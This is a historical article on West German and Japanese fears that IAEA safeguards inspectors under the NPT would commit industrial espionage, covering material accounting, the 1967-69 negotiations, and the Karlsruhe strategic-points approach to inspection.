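# West German and Japanese industrial-espionage objections to nuclear safeguards inspections

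## What are nuclear safeguards, and why did they reach into commercial plants?

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting checks, instruments and inspections used to verify that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957, carries them out. In 2025 it conducted nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

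Safeguards reach into commercial plants largely because of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and brought the whole civilian nuclear industry of most countries under inspection. During the negotiations, West Germany and Japan, which had large civilian nuclear industries and no nuclear weapons, objected that inspectors, who must go inside working plants, would carry out commercial secrets.

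### From reactor fuel to weapon material

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, an isotope (a variety of the element with its own atomic weight) that cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Uranium-235, the isotope that can, makes up about 0.7 per cent. Most power reactors need fuel with a few per cent of uranium-235, while a weapon usually needs around 90 per cent. The same process can raise the share to either level, so a plant that can make reactor fuel can in principle also make weapon uranium.

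Plutonium offers another way to make a bomb. It hardly occurs in nature but builds up in uranium reactor fuel as uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. While it stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, a bomb-maker can do little with it. Once a chemical plant has separated it, it can be used as reactor fuel or in a weapon, for which a few kilograms are enough.

The chain of plants through which this material passes is the nuclear fuel cycle. Four kinds of plant matter here:

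- An enrichment plant raises the proportion of uranium-235.
- A fuel fabrication plant turns uranium, or a mixture of uranium and plutonium, into fuel elements.
- A reactor uses the fuel to produce heat, and produces plutonium in it at the same time.
- A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel and separates out the plutonium and the remaining uranium.

All four have ordinary commercial uses. When the IAEA's Director General set out the principles of NPT inspection in 1970, he held that enrichment and reprocessing were not intrinsically military, and that safeguards therefore applied to them. David Fischer records this in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). Fischer helped negotiate the agency's founding statute and ran its external relations until 1981, so he writes as an insider, though often a candid one.

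Nuclear materials can be tracked, according to the IAEA's booklet *IAEA Safeguards* (1983), because most are easy to detect and can be measured accurately, unlike conventional explosives, poison gases or bacteria. In the early years they were also scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries. Inspectors could therefore treat them somewhat as an auditor treats money.

The audit has four parts, which the IAEA's *ready for negotiation* (1971) laid out for general readers. The state supplies design information, a description of the plant's layout and of the features relevant to safeguards. The operator keeps records of every significant movement of material. The agency receives reports based on those records, and it sends inspectors to find out whether the reports are correct. For any part of a plant and any period, the central sum is:

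material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is almost never exactly zero. Some material sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste, and instruments have measurement error, so there can be an apparent gain as well as a loss. The inspector has to report the size of the discrepancy and its uncertainty, and a large discrepancy calls for an explanation.

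At most reactors, much of this is counting, because fuel arrives and leaves in separate elements. Plants that handle material in bulk, as liquid, gas or powder, are much harder to safeguard, and Fischer describes accurate measurement there as the main technical problem for safeguards. The IAEA first tried its methods at a reprocessing plant in August and September 1967, at West Valley in New York State. Ten inspectors took part while the plant processed ten tons of spent low-enriched uranium fuel. The material unaccounted for was less than 0.3 per cent of the throughput.

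That was a respectable result, but 0.3 per cent of ten tons is still 30 kilograms. This hardly matters for low-enriched uranium, because nobody can build a bomb from it without enriching it further. At a plant separating one ton of plutonium a year, however, the same percentage would leave three kilograms unexplained, which is close to the amount in a weapon. The closing stock also sits in the plant's own tanks and pipes, so an inspector who stays at the gate cannot complete the calculation. The basic reason safeguards reached into commercial plants is that the material they cover is a product or by-product of ordinary manufacture, and someone has to measure it where the manufacturing happens.

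### Inspection before the NPT

The word "safeguards" acquired this sense in November 1945, when the United States, Britain and Canada declared that they would not share detailed knowledge of atomic energy until acceptable safeguards existed. By the early 1950s states had begun to export reactors and fuel anyway, under contracts in which the buyer promised peaceful use and the seller's officials could inspect to check. The IAEA booklet calls this an innovation in relations between states, since earlier agreements had relied mainly on good faith.

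The IAEA was supposed to take over inspections from the sellers, and many governments disliked the prospect. Fischer recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) that buyers might put up with friendly American inspectors to get the technology. But they thought it "little short of outrageous" that unknown foreigners, possibly from hostile countries, could demand entry to their most advanced plants.

Japan was an exception, proposing as early as September 1958 that the IAEA safeguard its American-assisted programmes. In January 1959 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved safeguards for a plant for the first time, by 16 votes to 2. The plant was JRR-3, a Japanese research reactor fuelled with uranium that Canada had in effect donated. Fischer reports that when the United States later insisted on replacing its own inspectors with the IAEA's, every one of its partners except Japan at first objected strenuously.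 The Japanese criticism that came ten years later therefore did not stem from a settled hostility to international inspection itself.

The first general system followed in 1961 and covered only reactors with a heat output of up to 100 megawatts. Governments were nervous about inspectors, partly because they already feared industrial and military espionage, so the rules gave them some control over visits. Each inspector needed the approval of the state being inspected, which could later withdraw it. The state also received at least a week's notice of a routine visit and could decide which route the inspector travelled. The agency made its first inspection in 1962, at a small research reactor in Norway.

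A Soviet reversal changed the scale of the safeguards system. Until 1963 the Soviet Union had sided with the system's opponents, above all India. In June of that year its delegate told a surprised Board that the Soviet Union had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. Fischer gives some weight to the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis and to Soviet regret at having helped China towards the bomb, but he has no doubt that the underlying cause was concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme.

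With both superpowers in favour, the Board adopted a new system in 1965 for reactors of every size, and extended it to reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel fabrication plants in 1968. The system did not cover enrichment because no non-nuclear-weapon state yet had an enrichment plant. By mid-1970, according to Fischer's figures, the Board had approved agreements with 32 states. These covered 82 plants, of which 68 were research reactors and only ten were power reactors. The other four included two pilot reprocessing plants.

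These agreements applied safeguards to particular items, such as a reactor that one country had sold to another, a shipment of fuel, or the plutonium that came out of it. According to the IAEA, most of them took over items from earlier agreements between buyer and seller. A state could therefore run an inspected reactor and build another, with its own technology and uranium, that inspectors would never see. The nuclear device India exploded in 1974 used no material under IAEA safeguards. Hiroshima for Peace notes that India, Israel and Pakistan, none of which has joined the NPT, still had agreements of this older kind at the end of 2019.

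The pre-NPT system was narrow in scope but gave inspectors wide powers once they arrived. It set no limit on access within a plant, and it allowed inspection of larger reactors at all times. A country with one or two imported reactors could tolerate this. Once it became clear that the leading industrial states would have to open all their nuclear facilities, they judged that the system left far too much to the agency's discretion.

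### Why Euratom had inspectors of its own

West Germany had stayed outside all this because it belonged to the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). West Germany, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg created Euratom in 1957 to develop nuclear energy together, and its founding treaty gave it an inspectorate.

That inspectorate had broad powers on paper. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), anyone who operates a nuclear plant must declare the plant's basic technical characteristics, and inspectors "shall at all times have access to all places and data", and to the people who handle the material. If an operator refuses entry, the Commission can seek a court order, and the penalties for breaking the rules go as far as withdrawing the operator's nuclear material. The only material exempt from safeguards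 is material being prepared for defence or held in a military establishment.

American policy helped to make Euratom's inspectors the only ones in most of Western Europe until 1978, when IAEA inspectors were let in. In 1958 the United States agreed to support a joint programme of nuclear power stations with a target of 1,000 megawatts of electricity by the end of 1963, and it let Euratom verify that whatever America supplied was used peacefully. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first Director General and himself an American, protested furiously. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, also objected, arguing that Euratom should not have a right of self-inspection, but neither man prevailed. Euratom already had a working system and the IAEA had none, but in Fischer's account the United States cared more about binding a peaceful Germany into Western Europe. The arrangement also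 denied the Soviet Union any oversight of West Germany's nuclear industry, the one it distrusted most.

West German firms were therefore already used to inspections by the time of the NPT. But Euratom's inspectors worked for a community that West Germany belonged to, and they had the same powers over civilian plants in France as in West Germany.

### Whom the treaty obliged

The NPT ended that equality. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises not to acquire such weapons. To verify that promise, Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory or under its control (UN Office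 for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Safeguards no longer depend on who supplied the material or the plant.

Article III does not require nuclear-weapon states to open any of their own plants to inspectors. Like all other parties, they may not export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply there.

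A state that already has the bomb, and may lawfully keep it, has little reason to divert plutonium from its own power stations. But exempting such states from inspection treated commercial competitors unequally. If West Germany, Japan and Italy joined the treaty, they would have to admit inspectors to every civilian plant that handled nuclear material. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, with which their firms would compete, would not, and France did not join until the 1990s. The declassified documents behind the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) record Italian unhappiness over what American officials reported as "second-class status". Bonn could hardly doubt that the eastern bloc had West Germany in mind, since in 1966 Poland and Czechoslovakia had offered to place their own nuclear activities under full IAEA safeguards if West Germany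 would do the same.

The West German and Japanese nuclear industries were at different stages. In the 1960s Japan mainly bought its plants and fuel from abroad. An agreement of September 1963 put all its American-supplied plants and fuel under IAEA safeguards, including two large reactors and 11 smaller reactors and test assemblies. Britain was supplying the Tokai-1 power station, which was due to start up in 1965. The NPT was new for Japan less because it brought inspectors than because it would let them inspect whatever Japanese industry might later design for itself.

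West Germany had a major nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe and technology of its own to sell. In the mid-1970s it contracted to supply Brazil with eight large power reactors, reprocessing technology and an enrichment process invented by the German scientist Erwin Becker. Fischer calls this the nuclear deal of the century for West Germany, although it went badly and Brazil had not finished any of the reactors by 1997. The sale came too late to be direct evidence of what German firms hoped for in 1967, but it shows where their ambitions led.

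Both countries also had reason to think that the most valuable plants were still to come. Since the 1950s, many governments had assumed in their planning that fast breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume, would eventually replace existing types, and that large reprocessing plants would supply the breeders with plutonium fuel. If they were right, inspectors would have the most to measure in the plants with the newest technology.

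### Timeline

- 1957: The IAEA's statute enters into force in July. The six founding members sign the Euratom treaty in Rome.
- 1967: In August the United States and the Soviet Union present an agreed draft of the NPT. It has no wording on safeguards, because they have not yet settled the matter with Euratom's members.
- 1968: A new joint draft follows in January. The UN General Assembly commends the treaty on 12 June, and it opens for signature on 1 July.
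- 1969: West Germany signs on 28 November under its new chancellor, Willy Brandt, and attaches a statement of its conditions, as the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* recounts.
- 1970–71: The treaty enters into force on 5 March 1970. Between June 1970 and March 1971 an IAEA committee meets 82 times to draft the model agreement (INFCIRC/153), the text on which safeguards agreements under the NPT are based.
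- 1975: West Germany ratifies the NPT on 2 May, together with Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Their safeguards agreement takes effect in February 1977.
- 1976: Japan ratifies on 8 June. Its safeguards agreement takes effect in December 1977.
- 1997: After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, the IAEA adopts the Additional Protocol, a model supplement that gives it more information and access to more places. The European Union now regards the protocol and the older agreement together as the current standard of verification, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), issued by its diplomatic service.

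## What did West German and Japanese critics fear, and was espionage their real reason?

The espionage objection came up almost as soon as the West German government saw a draft of Article III that named the IAEA. The United States showed this draft to Canada, Britain and the Euratom countries at the end of January 1967. On 1 February George McGhee, the American ambassador in Bonn, predicted serious opposition and warned that the Germans would bring up industrial espionage by East European inspectors. His warning appears in the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, an internal history of the agency that handled the treaty for the American government. Robert Lambert wrote it from American telegrams, and the government released it only in 2018. American note-takers therefore recorded the German and Japanese remarks in it,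 at a time when their government was trying to conclude the treaty.

### Who would spy, and on what?

A coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats governed West Germany at the time. Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger belonged to the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), which sat in parliament with its Bavarian sister party, the CSU. Foreign Minister Willy Brandt led the Social Democrats. The cabinet had apparently agreed in principle on 11 January not to oppose the treaty, but the public argument continued, and by mid-February the American embassy was describing it as "raging".

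*Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967), a memorandum to Secretary of State Dean Rusk dated 1 March, sorted the West German arguments against the treaty. Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, wrote that some critics worried that IAEA inspectors from communist countries would use Article III to spy on the nuclear industries of Western countries without nuclear weapons. He named two of these critics, the CDU deputy Erik Blumenfeld and the CSU deputy Guttenberg, and added "various scientists", whom he did not name.

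Critics suspected Western inspectors as well as communist ones. In *German Views on Non-Proliferation*, Thomson (1966) told a colleague in the British Foreign Office what he had heard from a West German planner. The Wilson Center's introduction to this letter says that British diplomats in 1967 found all six Euratom capitals worried that the IAEA would absorb Euratom's powers, and that inspectors from the nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and Britain, would then engage in commercial espionage. An inspector who had worked for a competing Western firm was arguably more dangerous than a communist one, since he would know what to look for and his old employer sold to the same customers.

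The critics seldom told American diplomats in detail what an inspector could learn, but much of it can be worked out from the audit itself. Suppose a fuel fabrication plant receives 100 tons of uranium in a year, ships 92 tons in finished fuel elements, sends away 5 tons as scrap and adds 3 tons to its stock. An inspector needs all of these figures to close the balance. A competitor who had them would know how much the plant makes and wastes, and could make a fair guess at its costs. He could also learn who its customers are from the shipping papers and how it is laid out from the design information. To check the closing stock, the inspector also has to walk through the plant, where a trained observer can notice things that appear on no form, such as the type of a furnace or the order of the steps.

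West German officials seem to have been bothered most by inspectors walking through their plants, judging by the remedies they proposed. When William Foster, the director of the American arms control agency, visited Bonn in March 1967, Brandt and Ambassador Schnippenkoetter, the West German disarmament commissioner, both discussed espionage with him. Schnippenkoetter suggested that safeguards should cover only the flow of fissionable material. The science minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, asked whether instruments could replace inspectors.

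Werner Marx, a CDU defence expert, had a related fear that the treaty would let the Soviet Union hobble West German research and industry by claiming that civilian projects secretly served a weapons programme. Such an accusation could harm a firm even if none of its secrets had been stolen, so confidentiality rules would not protect against it. A narrow definition of what inspectors are there to find would help.

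The West German government shared Marx's worry. In an aide-mémoire (a diplomatic note) of 3 February, it asked for a binding Soviet interpretation that would protect German nuclear research and industry from "inadmissible intervention". In April Wilhelm Grewe, its ambassador to NATO, asked for an anti-defamation clause in the preamble to stop hostile Soviet propaganda. The Americans refused, saying the clause would impinge on freedom of expression.

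### The Japanese version

Japan was friendlier at first. According to the U.S. Department of State history, Japanese diplomats were very sympathetic towards Article III in February 1967 and wanted it strengthened so that parties could not export nuclear materials and equipment to countries outside the treaty. This request suggests that Japan was not trying to avoid inspection. However, the Americans noticed from Japanese questions about the treaty's interpretation that Japan had been in close contact with the Germans.

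Inequality troubled them more. In March Ambassador Aoki told Foster that Japan's historic phobia about "unequal" treaties matched its concern about nuclear weapons. The word recalls the treaties that Western powers imposed on Japan in the nineteenth century. Aoki was complaining about the procedure for amending the NPT, but the same concern soon extended to inspections. In April Foreign Minister Takeo Miki proposed that safeguards apply to all states, which would have included those with nuclear weapons.

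According to the later part of the U.S. Department of State history, Ambassador Tanaka told the Americans in Geneva in September 1967 that Japanese industry disliked the IAEA's existing rules, and feared that a new Soviet draft would freeze them and open every facility to inspection. This complaint is useful evidence because Japan's American-supplied plants were already under IAEA safeguards, so Japanese operators had begun to live with the rules they were complaining about. West German firms knew only Euratom's inspectors and had to imagine what the IAEA's would do.

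The argument with Washington peaked in 1969, the year before Japan signed. According to The Japan Times, which drew on declassified diplomatic documents, Japan insisted on equality with the United States and the other nuclear powers, while the IAEA held that only states without nuclear weapons had to submit to inspection. The United States resisted strongly. Japan then asked instead for the treatment planned for Euratom, under which the IAEA would use inspections that others had already carried out.

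That change of aim is relevant to the question of motive. Equality with the United States would have meant either inspecting American plants too or exempting Japanese ones. Inspecting American plants would have satisfied national pride and evened out the competition, but it would not have protected secrets in Japanese factories. Treatment like Euratom's, which Japan eventually obtained, offered some protection because Japanese officials would do more of the measuring and foreigners less.

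By the time the Japanese government was deciding whether to ratify the NPT, the nuclear industry had come to support ratification. The Foreign Ministry's *Outline of Arguments For and Against Japan's NPT Ratification* (30 August 1974) lists the arguments in two columns. The column against ratification includes the claim, attributed to Professor Nozawa of the Tokyo Institute of Technology and others, that NPT safeguards would leak industrial secrets and hinder the nuclear industry. The opposite column cites the industry itself as wanting ratification for the sake of international cooperation and a stable supply of fuel. Fuel was a pressing concern because, as the officials noted, American enrichment contracts had since 1971 allowed the United States government to cancel them if they conflicted with its duties under the treaty.

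The officials also said that almost all of Japan's nuclear material was already under IAEA safeguards, and that the NPT version was simpler than the one in force. A Japanese firm that feared inspectors therefore had more to fear from staying out of the treaty, at least for its existing plants, which is nearly the reverse of Nozawa's argument. This doesn't show that industry was insincere in 1967. Since then, the IAEA had written new rules for NPT inspections, and Japan had reached an agreement in principle with the agency on equal treatment. Industry may well have dropped the complaint because it had got much of what it wanted.

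### Was the fear exaggerated?

The American government's first considered reply came on 8 February 1967, when Brandt met Rusk and Foster in Washington. Brandt showed little concern about the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions, which had agitated others in Bonn, but insisted that the treaty must not discriminate against West Germany in civilian nuclear development. On espionage, Foster told him that a host country could pass judgement on the nationalities in an inspection team, and that the United States had had no problem with the reactors it had voluntarily submitted for inspection.

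Others added to these answers. In March Foster told Stoltenberg that two men had needed only two days to inspect the Yankee reactor, an American power station. In April Vice President Hubert Humphrey told Kiesinger that the talk of industrial espionage was exaggerated, since most of the information was in the open literature.

Foster confirmed to the NATO allies in April that IAEA rules did not oblige a country to accept inspectors of any particular nationality. This is a good answer to Blumenfeld and Guttenberg, because West Germany could have kept out every Russian and every Pole. It is a much weaker answer to anyone worried about commercial rivals. A government with that worry would have had to refuse Americans and Britons as well, and the agency had few other people to send. In March 1967 Foster put the whole inspectorate at 12. A veto on inspectors also controls only who enters the plant,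 not who reads the inspector's report in Vienna.

The argument from American reactors was true but didn't answer the critics' concern. The two inspectors at Yankee had to count fuel elements and had little reason to look closely at anything else. In the bulk-handling plants that West Germany and Japan expected to build, an inspector would have to follow the process itself. The United States had also volunteered its reactors and could choose which ones to show, a choice Article III would not give a West German firm.

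A more serious problem with Humphrey's argument is that his own government did not act on it. In March 1967, when American and British officials were discussing which of their civilian plants the two countries might open to inspectors, the Americans said they would leave out uranium enrichment plants to avoid spreading the technology. They were worried about weapons rather than commercial competition, but if an inspector could carry enrichment technology out of an American plant, he could also carry it out of a West German one. Vikram Sarabhai, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, had told the Americans something similar in October 1966, before the Germans took the matter up. He said that safeguards might themselves spread nuclear knowledge by giving information to the inspectors.

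Foster conceded in Bonn that the IAEA's procedures could be abused, but said they were open to revision. This amounts to admitting that the critics had found a fault in the rules, whether or not anyone was likely to exploit it.

The charge that the critics exaggerated the risk of espionage is fair for power reactors of the kind that American firms were already selling around the world. But the American replies do not show that the critics exaggerated the risk for plants whose value lay in an unpublished process, and the Americans' own caution about enrichment suggests that they did not.

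### Was it a pretext?

Hughes thought that the economic and scientific objections were compelling, "at least to their proponents", but that the deepest opposition to the treaty was psychological, political and military. He spends two paragraphs of his eight pages on espionage and the Western replies to it.

He gave a good deal of evidence for this. Many West Germans suspected that the United States and the Soviet Union had made a deal behind their backs. Franz Josef Strauss, the CSU finance minister, called the treaty a "super-Yalta", after the 1945 conference where the wartime allies settled much of Europe's future without the Europeans. Strauss and perhaps 70 CDU and CSU deputies objected that the treaty would rule out a joint West European nuclear force. Others wanted to keep the option of nuclear-armed missile defences. Grewe complained that the treaty would "institutionalize inequality"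 among the main European countries, after West Germany had tolerated the existing inequalities in the hope that they were temporary.

None of these complaints is about inspectors, and some suggest an interest in nuclear weapons. The embassy in Bonn suspected that certain critics did not want to rule out West Germany's becoming a nuclear power one day. Hughes agreed, but added that none of them had shown any sign of wanting to start a weapons programme at the time. The option was plausible, as the National Security Archive cites a 1966 American intelligence estimate that West Germany could produce enough fissile material for a weapon within two years.

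The historians who have published these documents emphasize different fears. The National Security Archive stresses the conservatives' fear that signing would leave West Germany "defenseless" against Moscow. The Wilson Center's introduction to Thomson's letter stresses concerns about Euratom and commercial espionage, which it calls deep-seated. Yet the letter itself better fits the National Security Archive's reading. Thomson had asked Günther Diehl, the head of planning in the West German foreign ministry, what his government needed from a treaty. Diehl named two conditions, one about joint nuclear defence and one about East Germany, and neither concerned inspection. But this was October 1966, three months before the Americans showed their allies an Article III that named only the IAEA, so Diehl could hardly have objected to that clause.

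By April American intelligence had grown more suspicious. Hughes (1967), in *Has West Germany Decided to Try to Scuttle the Non-Proliferation Treaty?*, told the acting Secretary of State that the West German government might now have a deliberate policy of killing the treaty, so long as somebody else took most of the blame. He admitted that he had no direct evidence of such a decision, but inferred it because he thought it best explained the government's recent behaviour.

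The events that followed do not fit his inference very neatly. In mid-April the Americans agreed to several West German requests, including a reference to automated safeguards in the preamble and assurances about the supply of nuclear fuel. On 17 April, nine days after Hughes's warning, the West German ambassador in Washington told Humphrey that his government's two major concerns, further disarmament and the protection of civilian nuclear energy, had been "taken care of entirely". He had advised Bonn to support the treaty. A government using these concerns as a pretext would usually be harder to satisfy. But on 21 April Kiesinger was still calling the treaty a test of the solidity of the alliance, and according to the National Security Archive he never approved it.

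The most awkward evidence for the West German side is another aide-mémoire, dated 21 November, in which the government commented on an American draft that left room for an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA. The government preferred this draft to the Soviet one but regretted its mention of the IAEA's safeguards document, because it did not want to open the way to control of facilities. It also asked the United States to delay its own ratification until Euratom and the IAEA had reached a satisfactory agreement.

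Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, wrote to Rusk about this on the same day, and the U.S. Department of State history quotes him at length. The dispute was over the word "verification". The Americans meant that the IAEA would make full use of Euratom's accounts and inspections but still run its own inspection system. Fisher thought the West Germans were trying to make it mean that the IAEA could have no inspectors at all in the Euratom area. He wrote that the United States could not defend that position, since doing so would tell the world that nuclear arms control must wait because the West would not accept inspection. He did not believe the West German government would defend it in public either.

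If Fisher read the note correctly, the ban it demanded on IAEA inspectors would certainly have kept out spies. It would also have protected Euratom. That mattered even to people who weren't thinking about espionage, because if IAEA inspection displaced Euratom's, France, which did not intend to sign, might escape inspection altogether and gain a commercial advantage. The ban would also have suited a government that wanted to hide a weapons option from outsiders, though Euratom's own inspectors would still have been in the plants. The demand is consistent with all of these motives, so it doesn't show which was the real one.

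The demand also did not last. In December Kiesinger let McGhee know that a friendlier letter to President Lyndon Johnson had superseded the note. In January 1968 an American negotiator told Schnippenkoetter that the IAEA would need the same right of access to nuclear material in the Euratom countries as in other non-nuclear-weapon states. Schnippenkoetter foresaw difficult negotiations but agreed "in a general way".

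American officials disagreed about how much the inspection issue mattered. In December 1967 Philip Farley of the State Department proposed replacing Article III with a mere exhortation, because insisting on the article was doing heavy political damage in West Germany and Italy. The arms control agency replied that the allies' difficulties came mainly from Articles I and II, which ban the transfer and acquisition of nuclear weapons, and from their unlimited duration. Hughes's memorandum of 1 March supports the agency's view, and it deserves more weight than the agency's own opinion. Hughes was not defending any clause, while the agency had fought for Article III all year and had every reason to blame other articles.

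There is also evidence that the concern was genuine, since some of the people who voiced it wanted the treaty. Brandt favoured the treaty in principle and still raised espionage with Foster. Helmut Schmidt, who led the Social Democrats in parliament, also supported it, and insisted that countries like his must remain free to compete in the civilian and commercial uses of atomic energy. Supporters of the treaty had no use for a pretext to oppose it. They may have wanted concessions to show to the doubters, so their statements should be discounted slightly.

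The remedies West Germany sought also suggest that its fear of espionage was real. From March to December, its negotiators kept asking for inspections of materials rather than facilities. This is weak evidence on its own, since a country hiding a bomb program would also want inspectors to see less. Stoltenberg's question about automation is stronger evidence, because an instrument that measures plutonium day and night would make diversion harder to hide while helping firms keep outsiders away from their equipment.

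The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the CDU's parliamentary group in February 1967 that the draft would harm the country's industry and research. Earlier that month, the reactor expert Karl Wirtz had told ministers that they need not worry about losing the civilian by-products of weapons research. Both men had signed the Göttingen declaration of 1957, in which eighteen West German scientists refused to take any part in making nuclear weapons, so nobody could plausibly accuse Weizsäcker of objecting in order to protect a weapons program. However, Hughes records him warning of general harm, not of espionage in particular.

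The evidence on West German business has the same gap. The memorandum lists Fritz Berg, president of the Federation of German Industry, among those who feared that the treaty would deny their country the benefits of nuclear technology. This fear of being shut out of other people's knowledge is nearly the opposite of a fear of losing one's own. Hughes names no company that had complained about spies. Tanaka's report on Japanese industry is better evidence that firms worried about inspection itself, though it is second-hand.

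Canada is a useful comparison because nobody suspected it of wanting the bomb. Its diplomats also complained that Canadian firms might suffer if they had to accept IAEA inspectors and their competitors did not, and they indicated that American and British acceptance of safeguards might satisfy them. West German leaders responded similarly when Johnson promised in December 1967 to open American civilian plants to inspectors. Brandt called the promise a significant step towards equality of controls, and Kiesinger wrote to welcome it. Inspections of American plants would not protect West German secrets, so this warm response suggests that unequal treatment mattered at least as much as theft in the commercial complaint.

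The word "pretext" therefore fits only some of the critics. Strauss told a visitor in January 1968 that he would still resign if the government signed the treaty, so for him inspection was at most one more argument against it. Guttenberg, one of the two deputies Hughes named on the espionage issue, was also still firmly against the treaty at that point, after a year of concessions on safeguards. Brandt, Stoltenberg and the Japanese operators objected for the reasons they gave.

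### Why did negotiators have to meet it anyway?

The negotiators cared more about who would vote on the objection than about whether it was sincere. On 21 February 1967, Hughes passed on the embassy's estimate of opinion in the West German parliament. According to the embassy, most Social Democrats thought opposing the treaty was useless and harmful, since West Germany would have to sign anyway. It estimated that no more than 70 CDU and CSU deputies would vote against the treaty even if the text changed somewhat. The remaining Social Democrats and a majority of the CDU were between these two groups and hoped for assurances that the treaty would not damage the country's status as an industrial power.

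This count fits a little awkwardly with Hughes's own diagnosis. The deepest opposition may well have been political and military, but it came largely from people whom no redrafting would win over. The votes that could still change depended on industrial questions. A negotiator who dismissed espionage as a pretext would have been right about some of his opponents but lost the votes he needed.

In November 1967 the chief Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, told Foster that West German adherence was essential. The Soviet Union had previously been willing to do without a safeguards article, and American officials had told the West Germans so. The United States insisted on one, partly because it doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty without it. The Americans therefore could not remove the objection by dropping inspections, and a treaty without West Germany, the country that objected most,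 would not have been worth having.

After visiting Bonn in March 1967, Foster warned that unless the Americans separated the basic issues from gestures that merely helped German leaders at home, they would end up rewriting the treaty to suit West Germany and no one else. He recommended setting aside the demands that the Soviet Union would never accept and the ideas about Europe and the alliance that no non-proliferation treaty could settle. He also recommended showing the Germans how the United States could meet their "realistic concerns". He had already agreed with Brandt and Schnippenkoetter that safeguards should apply only to fissionable material.

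## How can an inspector check a plant without seeing its secrets?

When Foster agreed in Bonn that safeguards should apply only to fissionable material, nobody had yet shown how inspectors could track the material without examining the plant around it. A group at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, led by the physicist Wolf Häfele, started active work on this in August 1967. By then the Americans had promised West Germany a reference to automated safeguards in the treaty's preamble. The final preamble endorses using instruments at "certain strategic points", the places in a plant where inspectors can check the material without touring the rest.

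Ozga (2001) writes in *The Principles of Nuclear Control* that West Germany, supported by other industrial states, secured the strategic-points approach before anyone had proved it effective. The Soviet Union at first rejected strategic points, but gave way once the West Germans convinced it that they would not otherwise join the treaty.

### A box with few doors

*On Modern Safeguard in the Field of Peaceful Application of Nuclear Energy* (Gmelin, Gupta and Häfele, 1968) begins by conceding that it is virtually impossible to detect a bomb factory as such. But inspectors can make sure that the material in civilian plants stays there. If a building were perfectly tight, they would only have to check its walls and doors, and would not need to know how much plutonium it held or what the operator was doing with it.

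Real buildings are not that tight. Staff and tools go in and out, and waste leaves in drums. In reprocessing and fuel fabrication plants the material is a liquid or a powder, so a thief could remove it a little at a time. The Karlsruhe group therefore combined the box with measurements. In a fuel plant the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. Draw a boundary round the process. The space inside is a material balance area.
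2. Measure the nuclear material wherever it crosses the boundary, as feed, product, scrap or waste.
3. Take stock of what is inside at intervals, and compare it with what the books say should be there.
4. Seal, guard or film every other opening, so that nothing can bypass the measurements.

Stock-taking is awkward because the stock is deep inside the plant. Gmelin and colleagues proposed that the operator flush the material out of the pipes and vessels and past the exit, so that inspectors could measure it there as they would measure product, without touring the plant. They expected reprocessing plants to be washed out this way about twice a year anyway. An operator could instead count the stock in place if the result was accurate enough.

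The drawback, which Häfele's group acknowledged in November 1968, is that with one or two washouts a year, six to twelve months could pass before anyone detected a diversion. Their paper, in the US Atomic Energy Commission's *Safeguards Papers from ANS/AIF Winter Meeting* (1970), discusses two ways of estimating the stock while the plant is running. The first is to model how much each machine normally holds. The group thought little of this method because an operator could vary the amount at will and inspectors would need an intimate knowledge of the plant to build the model. The second is to tag some of the feed with a tracer isotope and time how long it takes to come out. If a plant processes 10 kg a day and the tagged material takes four days to emerge, there must be about 40 kg inside. This calculation works only if the material moves through in order without mixing, and the group said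 the technique needed much more development.

### Where to stand

Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission explained strategic points in 1971, when *Safeguards* published the recollections of five participants in the drafting of the model agreement, beginning with Ungerer (1971). Kratzer wrote that inspectors should normally go only to locations chosen in advance "where nuclear material can be most easily measured, contained or observed". They would then have fewer chances to pick up commercial information and would get in the way less.

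Choosing the right place to measure can spare inspectors from needing a whole category of secrets. To calculate from a reactor's power output how much plutonium its fuel contains, to within 1 or 2 per cent, they would need nearly every detail of its design and operation, including the operator's commercially valuable plans for raising its output. Gmelin and colleagues called this a dead-end road. They proposed waiting until the fuel reached the dissolver, the vessel at the entrance of a reprocessing plant where spent fuel becomes a liquid that inspectors can sample. Until then, inspectors would only have to make sure that every fuel element arrived. The proposal depended on operators reprocessing their fuel, as most then expected to do.

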